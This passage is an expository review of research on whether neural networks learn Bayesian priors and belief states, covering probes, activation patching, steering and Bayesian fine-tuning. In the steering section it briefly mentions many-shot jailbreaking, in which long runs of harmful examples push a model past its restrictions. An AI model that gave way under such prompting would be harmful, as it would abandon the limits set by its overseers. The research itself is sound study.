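Some effects also matched particular parts of the prior. One operation in the prior repeats strings, which resembles the way English can stack phrases, as in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". On most tests of such sentences, the distilled network handled deep stacking better than the ordinary one. Another operation copies a string within a sequence, and the distilled network was more likely to predict that a sentence would be repeated.

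### Did the network acquire the prior?

Good performance on languages drawn from a prior does not show that the network has acquired that prior. The theory of training on a mixture of sources doesn't show this either, because Ortega and colleagues derived their result for networks that adapt to a sequence while their weights stay fixed, whereas the distilled network adapts by gradient descent.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, tested whether meta-training gives networks a prior over languages. They meta-trained LSTMs on 5,000 languages, sampling simple languages more often for some networks and complex ones more often for others. If the networks had learned these priors, those trained more often on complex languages should have generalised worse from a few strings of a simple language. But the two groups showed no clear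 difference, and both did much better than networks without meta-training.

Goodale and colleagues then meta-trained networks on a single language, with its symbols reassigned at random each time. Some of these networks improved as much as those meta-trained on 5,000 languages, provided that the single language required more than a simple finite memory. This is surprising because a prior that puts all its probability on one rule should make any other rule very hard to learn. One of the languages that worked consists of strings of a's followed by the same number of b's and then the same number of c's. Goodale and colleagues think that this language teaches the network to count, and that the network can reuse the counter when it learns other languages.

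To test this explanation, the researchers repeated the experiment with gated recurrent units (GRUs), which resemble LSTMs but can't count in the same way. Meta-training did not help the GRUs. This supports the idea that the benefit comes from a counter, but the researchers did not look for one in the networks' activations. Their "complex" languages were also only moderately complex, because they capped the length of the grammars.

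*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that the distilled network has no prior in the usual sense. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning, whereas McCoy and Griffiths changed only the network's starting weights and then minimised the ordinary loss. The objection is partly about terminology, because an implicit prior only needs to describe how a network behaves. But Well and colleagues also found that the network doesn't behave like a Bayesian learner if its training continues.

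McCoy and Griffiths trained the network on each small dataset for only 6 to 15 passes through the data, depending on its size. Well and colleagues extended this to about 55 passes. The loss on the training strings kept falling, but the loss on new strings rose, most clearly for languages with many different strings. A Bayesian learner's conclusions depend on the data, not on how many times it sees them. The distilled network's bias therefore comes from both its starting weights and stopping training early. In special cases, this combination is equivalent to a Gaussian prior over the weights. Well and colleagues argue that those cases don't include this network, and that such a prior need not match the prior over languages anyway.

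Well and colleagues also question the score used to compare the network with the Bayesian model, since it covers only the 25 most probable strings. Many of these appear in the training data, and none tests whether the network can handle much longer strings. They therefore trained one of the published networks on strings of n a's followed by n b's and checked, for every n up to 1,000, whether it ended the string at the right point.

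| Training strings | Largest n in training | Original score | Largest n ended correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1.00 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1.00 | 45 |

A network that had learned the rule would be right for every n, as the Bayesian model is. The distilled network ended longer strings too early, by a margin that grew with n, even when its original score was perfect. Yet ten strings with at most four a's were enough for it to match up to 51 a's with the same number of b's. This shows a strong bias towards counting, and the gradual drift is what an imprecise counter would produce. More data did not extend this range. With 100,000 strings, the network was right only up to 45 a's, which suggests that the limit comes from the counter rather than from uncertainty about the rule.

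## Reading belief states from a network's activations

Researchers can run a network on some data without fine-tuning it and search its activations for a belief about whatever produced the data. To check whether they have found one, they need to know the correct belief. Most of this research therefore uses artificial data from hidden Markov models, for which Bayes' rule gives the correct belief after every symbol.

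### Updating a belief about a hidden state

At each step, a hidden Markov model emits a symbol and may move to another hidden state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Let η(s) be the observer's probability that the process is in state s just before the next symbol, and let P(x, s′ | s) be the probability that a process in state s emits x and moves to s′. The probability that the process emits x and ends up in s′ is then Σ_s η(s) P(x, s′ | s). Once the observer has seen x, Bayes' rule divides this by the total probability of x:

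η′(s′) = Σ_s η(s) P(x, s′ | s) / P(x), where P(x) = Σ_s′ Σ_s η(s) P(x, s′ | s)

The new belief depends only on the old belief and the new symbol, so the observer can forget everything else.

Suppose a process has two states. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in the first state and 0.2 in the second, and otherwise emits a 0. After each symbol, it stays in its state with probability 0.9. An observer who initially considers the states equally likely sees a 1. The probability that the process was in the first state when it emitted the 1 is 0.8. Since it may have switched afterwards, the observer's belief that it is in the first state for the next symbol is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second 1 raises this belief to 0.835. Further 1s never raise it above about 0.872, because the process may have switched states since the last symbol.

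Unlike in the coin examples, the order of the symbols matters here, because the more recent symbol gives more information about the current state. The belief is 0.433 after a 1 followed by a 0, and 0.567 after a 0 followed by a 1.

Each belief in this example also gives a different forecast. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is 0.2 + 0.6η, where η is the belief in the first state. We could therefore work out the belief from a network's activations even if they encoded only the forecast.

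### Why beliefs can form a fractal

With two hidden states, a belief is a point on a line from 0 to 1. With three, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state and the centre stands for equal probabilities. Such a shape is called a simplex. It has one corner for each state and one dimension fewer than the number of states.

Each symbol has its own update, which moves every point of the simplex. The set of beliefs that long sequences can produce therefore consists of one shrunken, distorted copy of itself for each possible last symbol. Each copy contains smaller copies for the second-to-last symbol, and so on, as in a fractal. In the two-state example, sequences that end in 1 give beliefs between 0.40 and 0.87, and those that end in 0 give beliefs between 0.13 and 0.60. These copies overlap, so little pattern is visible. In a triangle, the copies can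 spread out in two dimensions and form an intricate pattern.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process of this kind called Mess3. It has three states, each with its own letter. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, each with probability 0.05. It then emits a letter. The letter of the state it is now in has probability 0.85, and each of the other two letters has probability 0.075.

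After a single B, the belief in B's state is 85%. If the letter before it was also a B, the belief rises to 97%. If the letter before it was an A, the belief is 59% for B's state, 36% for A's and 5% for C's. If it was a C, the figures for A's and C's states are swapped. The last letter determines which region of the triangle the belief falls in, and the letter before it determines which of three smaller regions within that region.

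### Finding the fractal in a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer, with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, to predict the next letter of Mess3 sequences. It never saw the hidden states. They then ran it on every possible sequence of up to ten letters, recorded the residual stream at each position, and calculated the right belief for each sequence. Finally, they used linear regression to look for a map from activations to beliefs:

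b ≈ Wa + c

Here a is the vector of activations, b is the belief, and the regression chooses W and c to minimise the squared error. The fractal appeared when the researchers plotted the beliefs this map produced from the final layer's activations.

A regression with 64 inputs can overfit, so the researchers checked whether the fractal was a product of the fitting. They fitted the regression on a random 20% of the data, and the fractal still appeared when they plotted the other 80%. They also shuffled the beliefs, which kept the same fractal as the target but assigned each point to the wrong sequence. The regression then mapped every sequence to the centre of the triangle. With the unshuffled beliefs, the fractal emerged gradually during the network's training, and the regression's error fell as the network's predictions improved.

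These checks show that the activations contain the belief, but tests on Mess3 can't show that they contain more than a forecast of the next letter. The probability that the next letter is A is about 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in A's state, so the forecast determines the belief, as in the two-state example. The result was still not guaranteed, because a transformer's output layer works with the logarithms of probabilities, and there need not be a linear map from those to the probabilities.

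### Beliefs that contain more than the next forecast

To separate beliefs from forecasts, Shai, Marzen and colleagues used a second process, called Random-Random-XOR. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1, and then starts again. Suppose one observer knows that a new group of three is about to begin, while another knows that the first bit of a group was 0 and the second comes next. Both give the next bit even odds of being 0 or 1. But if it is 1, only the second observer can be certain that another 1 will follow.

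A recurrent network that discarded the difference between these beliefs would make worse predictions later, because its memory is its only record of the past. The researchers acknowledge that the argument is less clear for transformers, which can look back at the earlier symbols and recompute what they need at each position. They also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts this process perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly. Whether trained transformers encode the beliefs linearly is therefore an empirical question.

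The process has 36 distinct beliefs. The regression could not recover them well from any single layer, but it succeeded when the researchers concatenated the activations of all the layers. The distances between pairs of recovered beliefs matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than the distances between next-symbol forecasts (R² = 0.31). If the activations had contained only forecasts, the regression could not have distinguished the many beliefs that give the same forecast.

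Joining the layers' activations weakens this evidence in two ways. First, the regression could overfit, because it has at least four times as many inputs, while the process can produce at most about 1,300 different sequences of up to ten bits, and the published cross-validation covers only Mess3. Overfitting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because here too the error fell as the network's predictions improved. Second, the regression receives the activations of all the layers side by side, which no layer of the transformer does, so it could combine them into a belief state that the network never represents in one place.

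### How attention approximates the update

The exact update is sequential, because each new belief is calculated from the previous one. A transformer processes all positions in parallel. Its attention heads collect information from earlier positions by adding up vectors, each multiplied by a weight. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a sum could achieve. In their account, each symbol x_i separately corrects the belief that an observer would hold without any data:

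belief about the current state ≈ P(state) + Σ_i [P(state | x_i) − P(state)]

In the two-state example, the most recent symbol adds 0.24 to the starting belief of 0.5 if it is a 1 and subtracts 0.24 if it is a 0. Each further step into the past multiplies the correction by 0.8. The table compares the resulting sum with the exact belief in the first state.

| Symbols seen | Exact belief | Sum of corrections |
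|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 1, 0 | 0.433 | 0.452 |
| 0, 1 | 0.567 | 0.548 |
| 1, 1 | 0.835 | 0.932 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.862 | 1.086 |

The sum works well when the symbols conflict but overshoots when they agree, and after three 1s it is no longer a probability. It overshoots because each symbol's correction does not depend on the other symbols, whereas in an exact update the third 1 adds little to the evidence from the first two. Another part of the network has to correct the overshoot.

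Piotrowski and colleagues found both stages in single-layer transformers that they trained on different versions of Mess3. The attention weights hardly depended on the letters. Like the corrections, they were multiplied by about 1 − 3x for each step back, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. The vectors that attention added up pointed towards the three corners of a triangle, one for each letter. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the sum of corrections rather than the exact beliefs. The next part of the layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately, then bent this fractal into the shape formed by the exact beliefs.

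The theory also predicted when one attention head would not be enough. If x is greater than 1/3, the process tends to leave its current state, and the factor 1 − 3x is negative. Observing an A then makes A's state less likely one step later and more likely two steps later. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce corrections that alternate in sign. As predicted, networks with one head represented these beliefs incompletely and made worse predictions. Adding a second head solved the problem. The two heads added vectors that pointed in opposite directions and together produced the alternating pattern.

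Predictions about the weights are better evidence about how a network works than a successful regression, because they could have failed in many more ways. But the account applies to a narrow range of networks. The sum of corrections closely matched the activations only when each state emitted its own letter between 20% and 60% of the time. The original Mess3 experiment was outside that range, at 85%, and used a transformer with four layers. The second stage, in which the network turns the sum into the exact belief, also has no formula yet.

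### Beliefs about several things at once

Representing a belief about a complicated process can take many numbers. If a process has five independent parts with three states each, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a joint belief over them needs 242 numbers. An observer who keeps a separate belief about each part needs only two numbers per part, or ten in total, and loses no information as long as the parts remain independent given the observations.

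In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers learn a separate belief about each part of a process or one joint belief about all the parts. They combined three Mess3 processes with two processes of a more general type, whose hidden states also have three dimensions. Each combination of the five processes' symbols became a single token, which gave 432 tokens with nothing to show that they had parts. After training, 11 directions in the residual stream accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, compared with 10 for ideal separate beliefs and 135 for ideal joint ones. This network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the ideal joint beliefs, but networks with 480 gave similar results.

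The output layer could explain much of this finding. The probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A network that outputs log probabilities therefore needs only about a dozen directions to make perfect forecasts, whatever beliefs about hidden states it encodes. The researchers also chose processes in which the forecast for each part determines the belief about that part. They say their experiments concern how the network arranges this information, not whether that information goes beyond the next token.

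They then added noise to test whether networks prefer separate beliefs even when these are inadequate. With some probability, a random token replaced the real one. An observer now has to consider that a token might be noise, which carries no information about any of the parts. This links the beliefs about the parts, because each token is informative about either all of them or none. Separate beliefs leave out this link, so they produce worse forecasts.

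At every noise level, the activations first collapsed to about ten directions within a few hundred training steps. When noise replaced 20% of the tokens, they stayed near ten. At higher noise levels, they later spread into more directions, and the forecasts improved. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards separate beliefs. Another possible explanation is that the network learns whatever reduces the loss fastest, and that most of the early gains come from tracking each part on its own. Either way, the network goes through a stage of treating the parts as independent when they are not. Recurrent networks and LSTMs also tended towards separate beliefs, though less cleanly as their size increased.

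The parts of a process can also influence each other. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on the behaviour of two simple agents, each with a hidden memory state. Each agent's output was the other's input, and each token recorded what both had done. The paper proved that the ideal beliefs about the two agents stay independent if they start out independent, because the observer sees everything that passes between them. Linear regression recovered the beliefs about both agents from the last layer with an R² of at least 0.992 on held-out sequences. In a version with five agents, joint beliefs would have needed 124 directions to account for 95% of their variation, about eleven times as many as the networks used.

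Hiding one agent's actions from the network made its task harder, because an observer who doesn't know what one agent did has to consider which combinations of the agents' hidden states fit what the other did next. This links the observer's beliefs about the two agents. In one family of processes, representing the ideal beliefs took 8 directions when both agents' actions were visible and about 22 when one agent's were hidden. The trained networks used an average of 16 directions in the first case and 27 or 28 in the second, depending on which agent's actions were hidden, and the number rose in all ten comparisons.

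This result is hard to explain by forecasts alone. With one agent hidden, there were only three possible tokens, so two numbers are enough to state a forecast. Most of the 27 directions must therefore contain something else. It could be the linked beliefs or just a record of earlier tokens, and we can't tell which by counting directions.

### Topics in real documents

Nobody knows which hidden process produces ordinary text, so researchers who study language models have to choose one to look for. Zhang and colleagues chose a document's mix of topics because it depends little on word order. They used a standard topic model in which each topic is a probability distribution over words. A document might be 70% about war and 30% about politics. The topic model generates each word by sampling a topic in these proportions and then sampling a word from that topic.

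They first trained a small transformer on artificial documents generated by a model with five topics, in which word order carried no information. They then trained a linear probe to predict each document's mix of topics from the transformer's activations. When documents tended to have one dominant topic, the probe identified the largest topic 83% of the time, compared with 87% for a topic model fitted to the same documents. When the topics were mixed more evenly, the probe was right 70.5% of the time and the topic model 80%.

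However, a much simpler model did better than the transformer. It gave each word a vector, trained together with the probe, and scored 86% and 79% in the same two settings. Word counts are sufficient statistics for the mix of topics, so a probe that can tell which words are in a document can estimate the topics itself. The transformer might therefore have contributed nothing except a separate code for each word.

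To test whether transformers only record which words have appeared, Zhang and colleagues trained five transformers, each on documents from a different set of topics, and probed each one for all five sets. If the transformers recorded only the words, a probe should recover any set of topics from any of them. The probes did well only on the topics that the transformer had been trained on. The transformers had evidently kept the information that was useful for their own topics and lost much of the rest.

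The researchers then fitted topic models to Wikipedia articles and newsgroup posts, and probed existing language models for the topics these had found. With 20 topics, the probe identified a Wikipedia article's largest topic 87% of the time for GPT-2 and about as often for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For newsgroup posts, it did so 61% of the time for GPT-2 and 63% for Llama 2. With a randomly initialised GPT-2, the probe still scored 58% on Wikipedia and 27% on newsgroups, compared with 5% for guessing. On newsgroup posts, the probe also did better at positions where the model predicted the text better.

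These experiments are less direct evidence of Bayesian beliefs than those with hidden Markov models. The percentages in a mix of topics describe the document, not anyone's uncertainty about it. An observer could be sure that an article is 70% about war, or could consider 70% the best estimate after reading one sentence. De Finetti's theorem is about this uncertainty, which it represents as a posterior over possible mixes. The probe's target was a single mix for each document, so its success doesn't show that the models encode uncertainty about the mix.

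### Searching a language model without a target

Another approach is to search a language model's activations for simplex shapes. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) did this with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called latents, out of many thousands. Levinson grouped the 16,384 latents of one layer into clusters, each lying close to a low-dimensional subspace, then fitted a simplex to each cluster's activity. Thirteen clusters looked like a simplex with at least three corners.

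The method worked moderately well on a transformer whose beliefs were known. The process had five parts and 432 tokens, and the search found all five beliefs without being given them in advance, with a mean R² of 0.61.

In Gemma there are no known beliefs to compare with, and a simplex can appear for other reasons. For example, three latents that are active in instructions, advertisements and lists of data respectively could trace out a triangle even if the model never represents a mixture of the three. Levinson therefore tested whether a text's position in the simplex predicted next-token probabilities better than any single latent in the cluster did, both near the corners of the simplex and in its interior.

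Five of the 13 clusters passed at least one of the two tests, and two passed both. As a control, Levinson had grouped latents at random, and three of those clusters had also looked like simplices. None of the three passed either test in the published figures, although one did according to a caption. With so few controls, this is weak evidence. If random clusters were just as likely to pass as real ones, and five of the 16 passed, there would still be a 29% chance that all five were among the 13 real clusters.

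A cluster could also pass the test without representing a belief. A position in a triangle consists of two numbers, and two ordinary features that both affect the next token could easily predict that token better than one feature could. The cluster that Levinson highlights seems to distinguish text in the first, second and third person. It passed near the corners but failed in the interior, where a single latent predicted the next tokens better. A belief should matter most in the interior, where a reader would be unsure which kind of text it is.

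### What a linear probe can't show

A probe can perform part of the computation that researchers attribute to the network. For example, a network might only store the last ten symbols, each in its own part of the residual stream. Each symbol contributes a fixed amount to the sum of corrections, so a linear probe could calculate that sum from the stored symbols. If the sum is close to the exact belief, the probe will score well even though the network computes neither the sum nor the belief.

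This may be why Ehrlich and colleagues got such high scores from networks with random weights. In a version of their experiment with the two agents' roles swapped, the R² for both agents was at least 0.83 before training and at least 0.998 after. Training greatly reduced the unexplained share of the variation, from as much as 17% to 0.2% or less, but an R² of 0.99 is much less impressive when the starting point is 0.83 instead of zero.

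Shuffling the beliefs, done both by Ehrlich and colleagues and by Shai, Marzen and colleagues, rules out overfitting by showing that the regression can't fit targets unrelated to the input. It doesn't address this problem, though, because a probe that calculates beliefs from stored symbols would pass the same check. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one is more informative. Zhang and colleagues did so with GPT-2, and their test with five sets of topics serves a similar purpose. Ehrlich and colleagues also probed for the belief from two positions earlier, which the trained network encoded less accurately than the current one.

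The choice of process can also help. In Random-Random-XOR, a single bit gives no information about the process's position in its cycle of three, so no weighted sum of the individual bits can reveal it. If a linear probe finds that position, the network must already have combined the bits nonlinearly.

Researchers also choose which beliefs to train the probe to predict, and a good fit doesn't rule out other descriptions. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, each with its own states to hold beliefs about. Shai, Marzen and colleagues argue that the smallest model is the natural choice, but if a regression can recover beliefs about that model's states, it can also recover any other beliefs that are a linear function of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their topic model is unlikely to match whatever analysis a language model performs.

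One remedy is to compare rival targets, as was done with beliefs and forecasts for Random-Random-XOR. Another is to use methods that need no target. When Piotrowski and colleagues plotted the directions in which the activations varied most, the fractals appeared without any regression on beliefs. Counting directions needs no target either, though many different representations could have the same count. Levinson's search takes this approach furthest, which leaves nothing to check its results against.

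Finally, a network may not use the information a probe can read from its activations, as may have happened with the Othello boards. Better controls on the probe can't settle this, because they only test what the activations contain. Shai, Marzen and colleagues say they did not test whether their transformer uses its beliefs to make predictions. Ehrlich and colleagues did test this, by changing the activations. They couldn't write in a new belief simply by running their probes in reverse, apparently because the probes sometimes relied on directions that varied with the belief but had little effect on the output.

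## Changing a network's beliefs to test whether it uses them

A network could contain a belief without using it. Suppose a network predicts the two-state process from the previous section, where the probability of a 1 is 0.2 + 0.6η and η is the belief in the first state. It stores η in one part of its activations and the forecast in another, and its output depends only on the forecast. A probe could read η from either part, because the two numbers always change together. But overwriting the stored η would leave the output the same, while overwriting the forecast would change it.

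Researchers can make such changes by activation patching. They run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with activations recorded on another input, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. If the output moves towards the one for the other input, the replaced activations probably contained information that the network uses. Steering instead adds a vector to the activations:

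h′ = h + m·d

Here h is the original vector, d is a direction and m sets the strength. A common choice for d is the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts.

To show that a network uses a belief, researchers need to predict which output the changed belief should produce. They can do this with an ideal Bayesian observer. A change in the output alone is not enough, because damage to almost any part of a network can change its output.

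### Teaching a language model to infer preferences

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had language models recommend flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model saw three flights and recommended one, then learned which one the user preferred. Each flight had a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. Each user had a fixed, hidden weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature. There were 624 users, presumably all 625 combinations of weights except the one where every weight is zero.

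A user values a flight by multiplying each feature, scaled from 0 to 1, by its weight and adding the results. Suppose a user has a weight of −1 for price, −0.5 for duration, and 0 for every other feature. A cheap, long flight with a price of 0.1 and a duration of 0.8 is worth −0.5. A more expensive, shorter flight with a price of 0.6 and a duration of 0.1 is worth −0.65, so the user picks the cheap one.

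The ideal observer starts with equal probabilities for all 624 users. After each round, Bayes' rule removes those who would have chosen differently. The observer then recommends the flight with the highest expected utility, which is its value averaged over the remaining users:

EU(flight) = Σ_θ P(θ | choices so far) × U(flight, θ)

The observer's recommendations matched the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B scored 37% both times, barely better than guessing. Llama 3 70B improved from 45% to 58%, and human participants improved from 39% to 47%.

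Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three smaller models on ten conversations with each user. One version of each model learned to recommend the flight the user wanted, and another learned to copy the observer, which often guessed wrong, particularly in the early rounds. After five rounds, Gemma's accuracy was 61% when tuned on the true answers and 76% when tuned on the observer's recommendations. Gemma was also more accurate at recommending hotels, a task it had not trained on, after tuning on the observer's recommendations (66%) than after tuning on the true answers (53%) or without tuning (37%).

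The observer's guesses were sometimes wrong, yet they taught the model better than the users' true choices did. The derivation by Ortega and colleagues implies that a network trained on the true choices should also approach Bayesian predictions, given unlimited data. But there were only 6,240 conversations, and in the early rounds nobody could have predicted many of the users' choices from what the model had seen. The observer's recommendations contain less noise because they depend only on information the model also has. Qiu and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the observer's guesses teach the model to maintain uncertainty. Accuracy alone can't confirm this, and they recommend testing it with probes and causal interventions.

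### Four requirements for a Bayesian decision-maker

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. They compared the unmodified Gemma 2 9B with the versions that Qiu and colleagues had tuned on the observer's recommendations (the Bayes-tuned model) and on the true answers (the answer-tuned model). They set four requirements for a Bayesian decision-maker:

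- It acts as the observer does.
- Its activations represent the observer's beliefs.
- Its recommendations depend on those beliefs.
- It turns beliefs into choices as expected utility prescribes.

The Bayes-tuned model made the same recommendation as the observer 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the answer-tuned model and about a third for the unmodified one. Reordering the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either tuned model, as expected if the user's preferences are fixed. When the Bayes-tuned model disagreed with the observer, it gave the observer's second and last choices average probabilities of 52% and 17%. The answer-tuned model gave them 48% and 26%, so its mistakes were less like those of an observer choosing between two close options.

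To compare probabilities as well as recommendations, Tsvilodub and colleagues converted the observer's expected utilities into probabilities:

P(flight j) = exp(β EUⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(β EUᵢ)

A larger β gives more probability to the best flight. If the expected utilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the best flight gets 44% when β is 1 and 72% when β is 4. With β at 1, the observer gave its top choice 46% on average, while the Bayes-tuned model gave its own 74%. Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as a sign that the tuned models may be less sensitive to uncertainty. But the observer's 46% depends on β, which the researchers chose, and these users always pick the best flight. The observer's top choice in the fifth round was right 81% of the time, so an ideal forecast of the user's choice would give it 81% on average, and by that standard 74% is not too decisive. A more informative test is whether a model is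 uncertain in the same cases as the observer. The correlation between their uncertainties was 0.61 for the Bayes-tuned model and 0.30 for the answer-tuned one.

For the second requirement, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the observer's beliefs about each feature before and after the user's choice in the fifth round. The divergence between the decoded and correct beliefs was 0.25 for the prior and 0.35 for the posterior in the Bayes-tuned model, and 0.40 and 0.45 in the answer-tuned one. For the prior, a probe that always predicted equal probabilities would have had a divergence between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. The probes did little better than that on the unmodified model, so fine-tuning must have produced most of the belief information they found in the other two. The beliefs became readable between about layers 15 and 25.

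In both tuned models, however, having a decoded prior closer to the observer's was not significantly associated with assigning the three flights probabilities closer to the observer's. The beliefs could still matter, because the difficulty of the choice could hide their effect. A model with badly wrong beliefs can recommend the best flight if it is much better than the others, but a small error can change the recommendation when two flights are nearly equal. The researchers therefore had to change the beliefs themselves.

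### Injecting a belief

To inject a belief, such as a strong preference for short flights, Tsvilodub and colleagues found the 500 training conversations in which the observer believed in that preference most strongly. They averaged the model's activations over these conversations to get a vector v, then moved the activations in a new conversation halfway towards it:

h′ = 0.5h + 0.5v

The researchers injected the belief in eight consecutive layers, at the token with the user's feedback on round four and at the next 32 tokens. They also gave the observer the same belief, which changed its recommendation in 31–38% of the test conversations, depending on the preference. In those conversations the model should switch to the same flight as the observer, and in the others it should keep its recommendation. The researchers averaged the success rates for the two groups, so a model unaffected by the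 injection would score 0.5.

The Bayes-tuned model scored 0.77 and the answer-tuned model 0.52 (0.54 in the appendix). Adding a random vector of the same size hardly changed any recommendations, so the effect was not due to general disruption. When the Bayes-tuned model failed to follow the observer, it was usually because it didn't switch. When it did switch, it chose the right flight about 84% of the time.

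Changing a single token in a single layer had no effect. In a preliminary test with one preference, the researchers replaced the activations completely. The table shows how often the Bayes-tuned model responded correctly in that test.

| Tokens changed | Layers changed | Switched when it should | Stayed when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 16% | 94% |
| 4 | 8 | 28% | 98% |
| 32 | 1 | 60% | 89% |
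| 32 | 8 | 96% | 76% |

The number of tokens edited mattered more than the number of layers. Editing only a few tokens leaves the old evidence in the others, where attention can still retrieve it. Editing several layers also matters, because a later layer can restore what an earlier edit removed.

The model may also never gather its belief in one place. An observer can update its belief after every round and carry only the result forward, or it can keep all the evidence and combine it when it needs a recommendation. Both methods give the same posterior. To test which method the model follows more closely, Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked some of its attention connections. Its agreement with the observer fell from 84% to 56% when information could pass only from round to round, and to 68% when the model had to combine all the rounds at the end. Blocking the same number of connections at random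 reduced agreement to between 28% and 38%. The model therefore seems to rely more on combining evidence at the end, much like the small transformers in which Piotrowski and colleagues found a sum of separate corrections. But neither method describes the model fully, since both restrictions lowered its agreement with the observer.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the injection results. First, the researchers chose the layers and tokens that worked for the Bayes-tuned model, so the answer-tuned model might use beliefs that it stores elsewhere. Second, the vector v contains whatever the 500 conversations have in common, which could include a record that the user kept choosing short flights. A model that stored this record without summarising it as a belief about preferences could respond to the injection in the same way.

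### As Bayesian as their beliefs allow

The answer-tuned model may do worse because its beliefs are poorer or because it uses them less well. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by injecting each model's beliefs into the other. The answer-tuned model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.61 with the Bayes-tuned model's beliefs, while the Bayes-tuned model's score fell from 0.77 to 0.61 with the answer-tuned model's beliefs.

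So if we start from the answer-tuned model with its own beliefs, replacing either the beliefs or the model that receives them adds 0.09, while replacing both adds 0.25. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the models differ in both the quality of their beliefs and how they use them. However, the two models might encode the same belief in slightly different ways. Each swap would then give a model a vector it can't decode properly, which would worsen both mixed scores even if the beliefs were equally good.

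In another test, which avoids this problem, the researchers decoded each model's beliefs with probes and put them into the observer's formula for expected utility. This shows how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the same beliefs. The table gives agreement with the observer for the main model and the two others that Qiu and colleagues tuned. For Llama and Qwen, the models' own agreement is calculated from the published differences.

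| Model | Tuned on | Model's own recommendations | Calculated from its decoded beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Observer's recommendations | 84% | 86% |
| Gemma | True answers | 69% | 78% |
| Llama | Observer's recommendations | 83% | 86% |
| Llama | True answers | 72% | 82% |
| Qwen | Observer's recommendations | 73% | 80% |
| Qwen | True answers | 68% | 74% |

The Bayes-tuned Gemma is "as Bayesian as its beliefs allow" in the sense that an exact calculation with its beliefs would do only two percentage points better. It would need better beliefs to agree with the observer more often than that. The answer-tuned Gemma's beliefs would support much better recommendations than it makes.

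The results for Llama were similar, but those for Qwen differed. Qwen's Bayes-tuned version fell seven points short of what its beliefs would allow, slightly more than its answer-tuned version did. Injecting beliefs also had a weaker effect in Llama than in Gemma, and almost none in Qwen. Yet the Bayes-tuned Qwen agreed with the observer more often than the answer-tuned one. Bayesian tuning can therefore improve recommendations even when researchers can't show that the model uses the beliefs they decode.

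The calculation also depends on the probes. If a linear probe misses part of a belief, the calculation underestimates what an ideal decision-maker could do with the full belief. If the probe does some of the inference itself, the calculation attributes to the model a belief it doesn't have.

### Steering as a change of prior

Tsvilodub and colleagues changed a belief at one point in a conversation and checked the resulting choice. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, instead measured how steering combines with the evidence in a prompt. They propose that steering changes a model's prior for a concept, while examples in the prompt provide evidence for it. In log odds, the two effects then add up:

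log odds of the concept = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples and b is the log prior odds without steering. The researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to the model's answers.

In their main experiments, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would make certain statements. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They measured the probability that the next answer would also fit the persona. "Yes" was the fitting answer to only half of the questions, so a general preference for "yes" could not explain the results.

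The formula predicts how many examples the model needs before the persona becomes more likely than not. Suppose b is −4, γ is 0.5 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the log odds reach zero at 64 examples, where 0.5√N = 4. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, 16 examples are enough. Near this threshold, a small change in steering strength or prompt length can change the model's behaviour abruptly. This is relevant to many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of harmful examples leads a model to stop following its usual restrictions.

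The fitted formula closely matched the model's probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98. The correlation for the predicted thresholds was 0.97. These results are good evidence that the two effects add up in log odds over the range tested, but weaker evidence that steering changes a prior, because adding the same amount of evidence to every prompt would have the same effect. Bigelow and colleagues call the change a prior because it doesn't depend on the prompt.

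The evidence term also differs from what an ideal observer would use. If the examples are independent, each should add the same amount to the log odds, which would make α zero. A positive α means that later examples count for less. Bigelow and colleagues added α to the Bayesian update because earlier studies had found this pattern.

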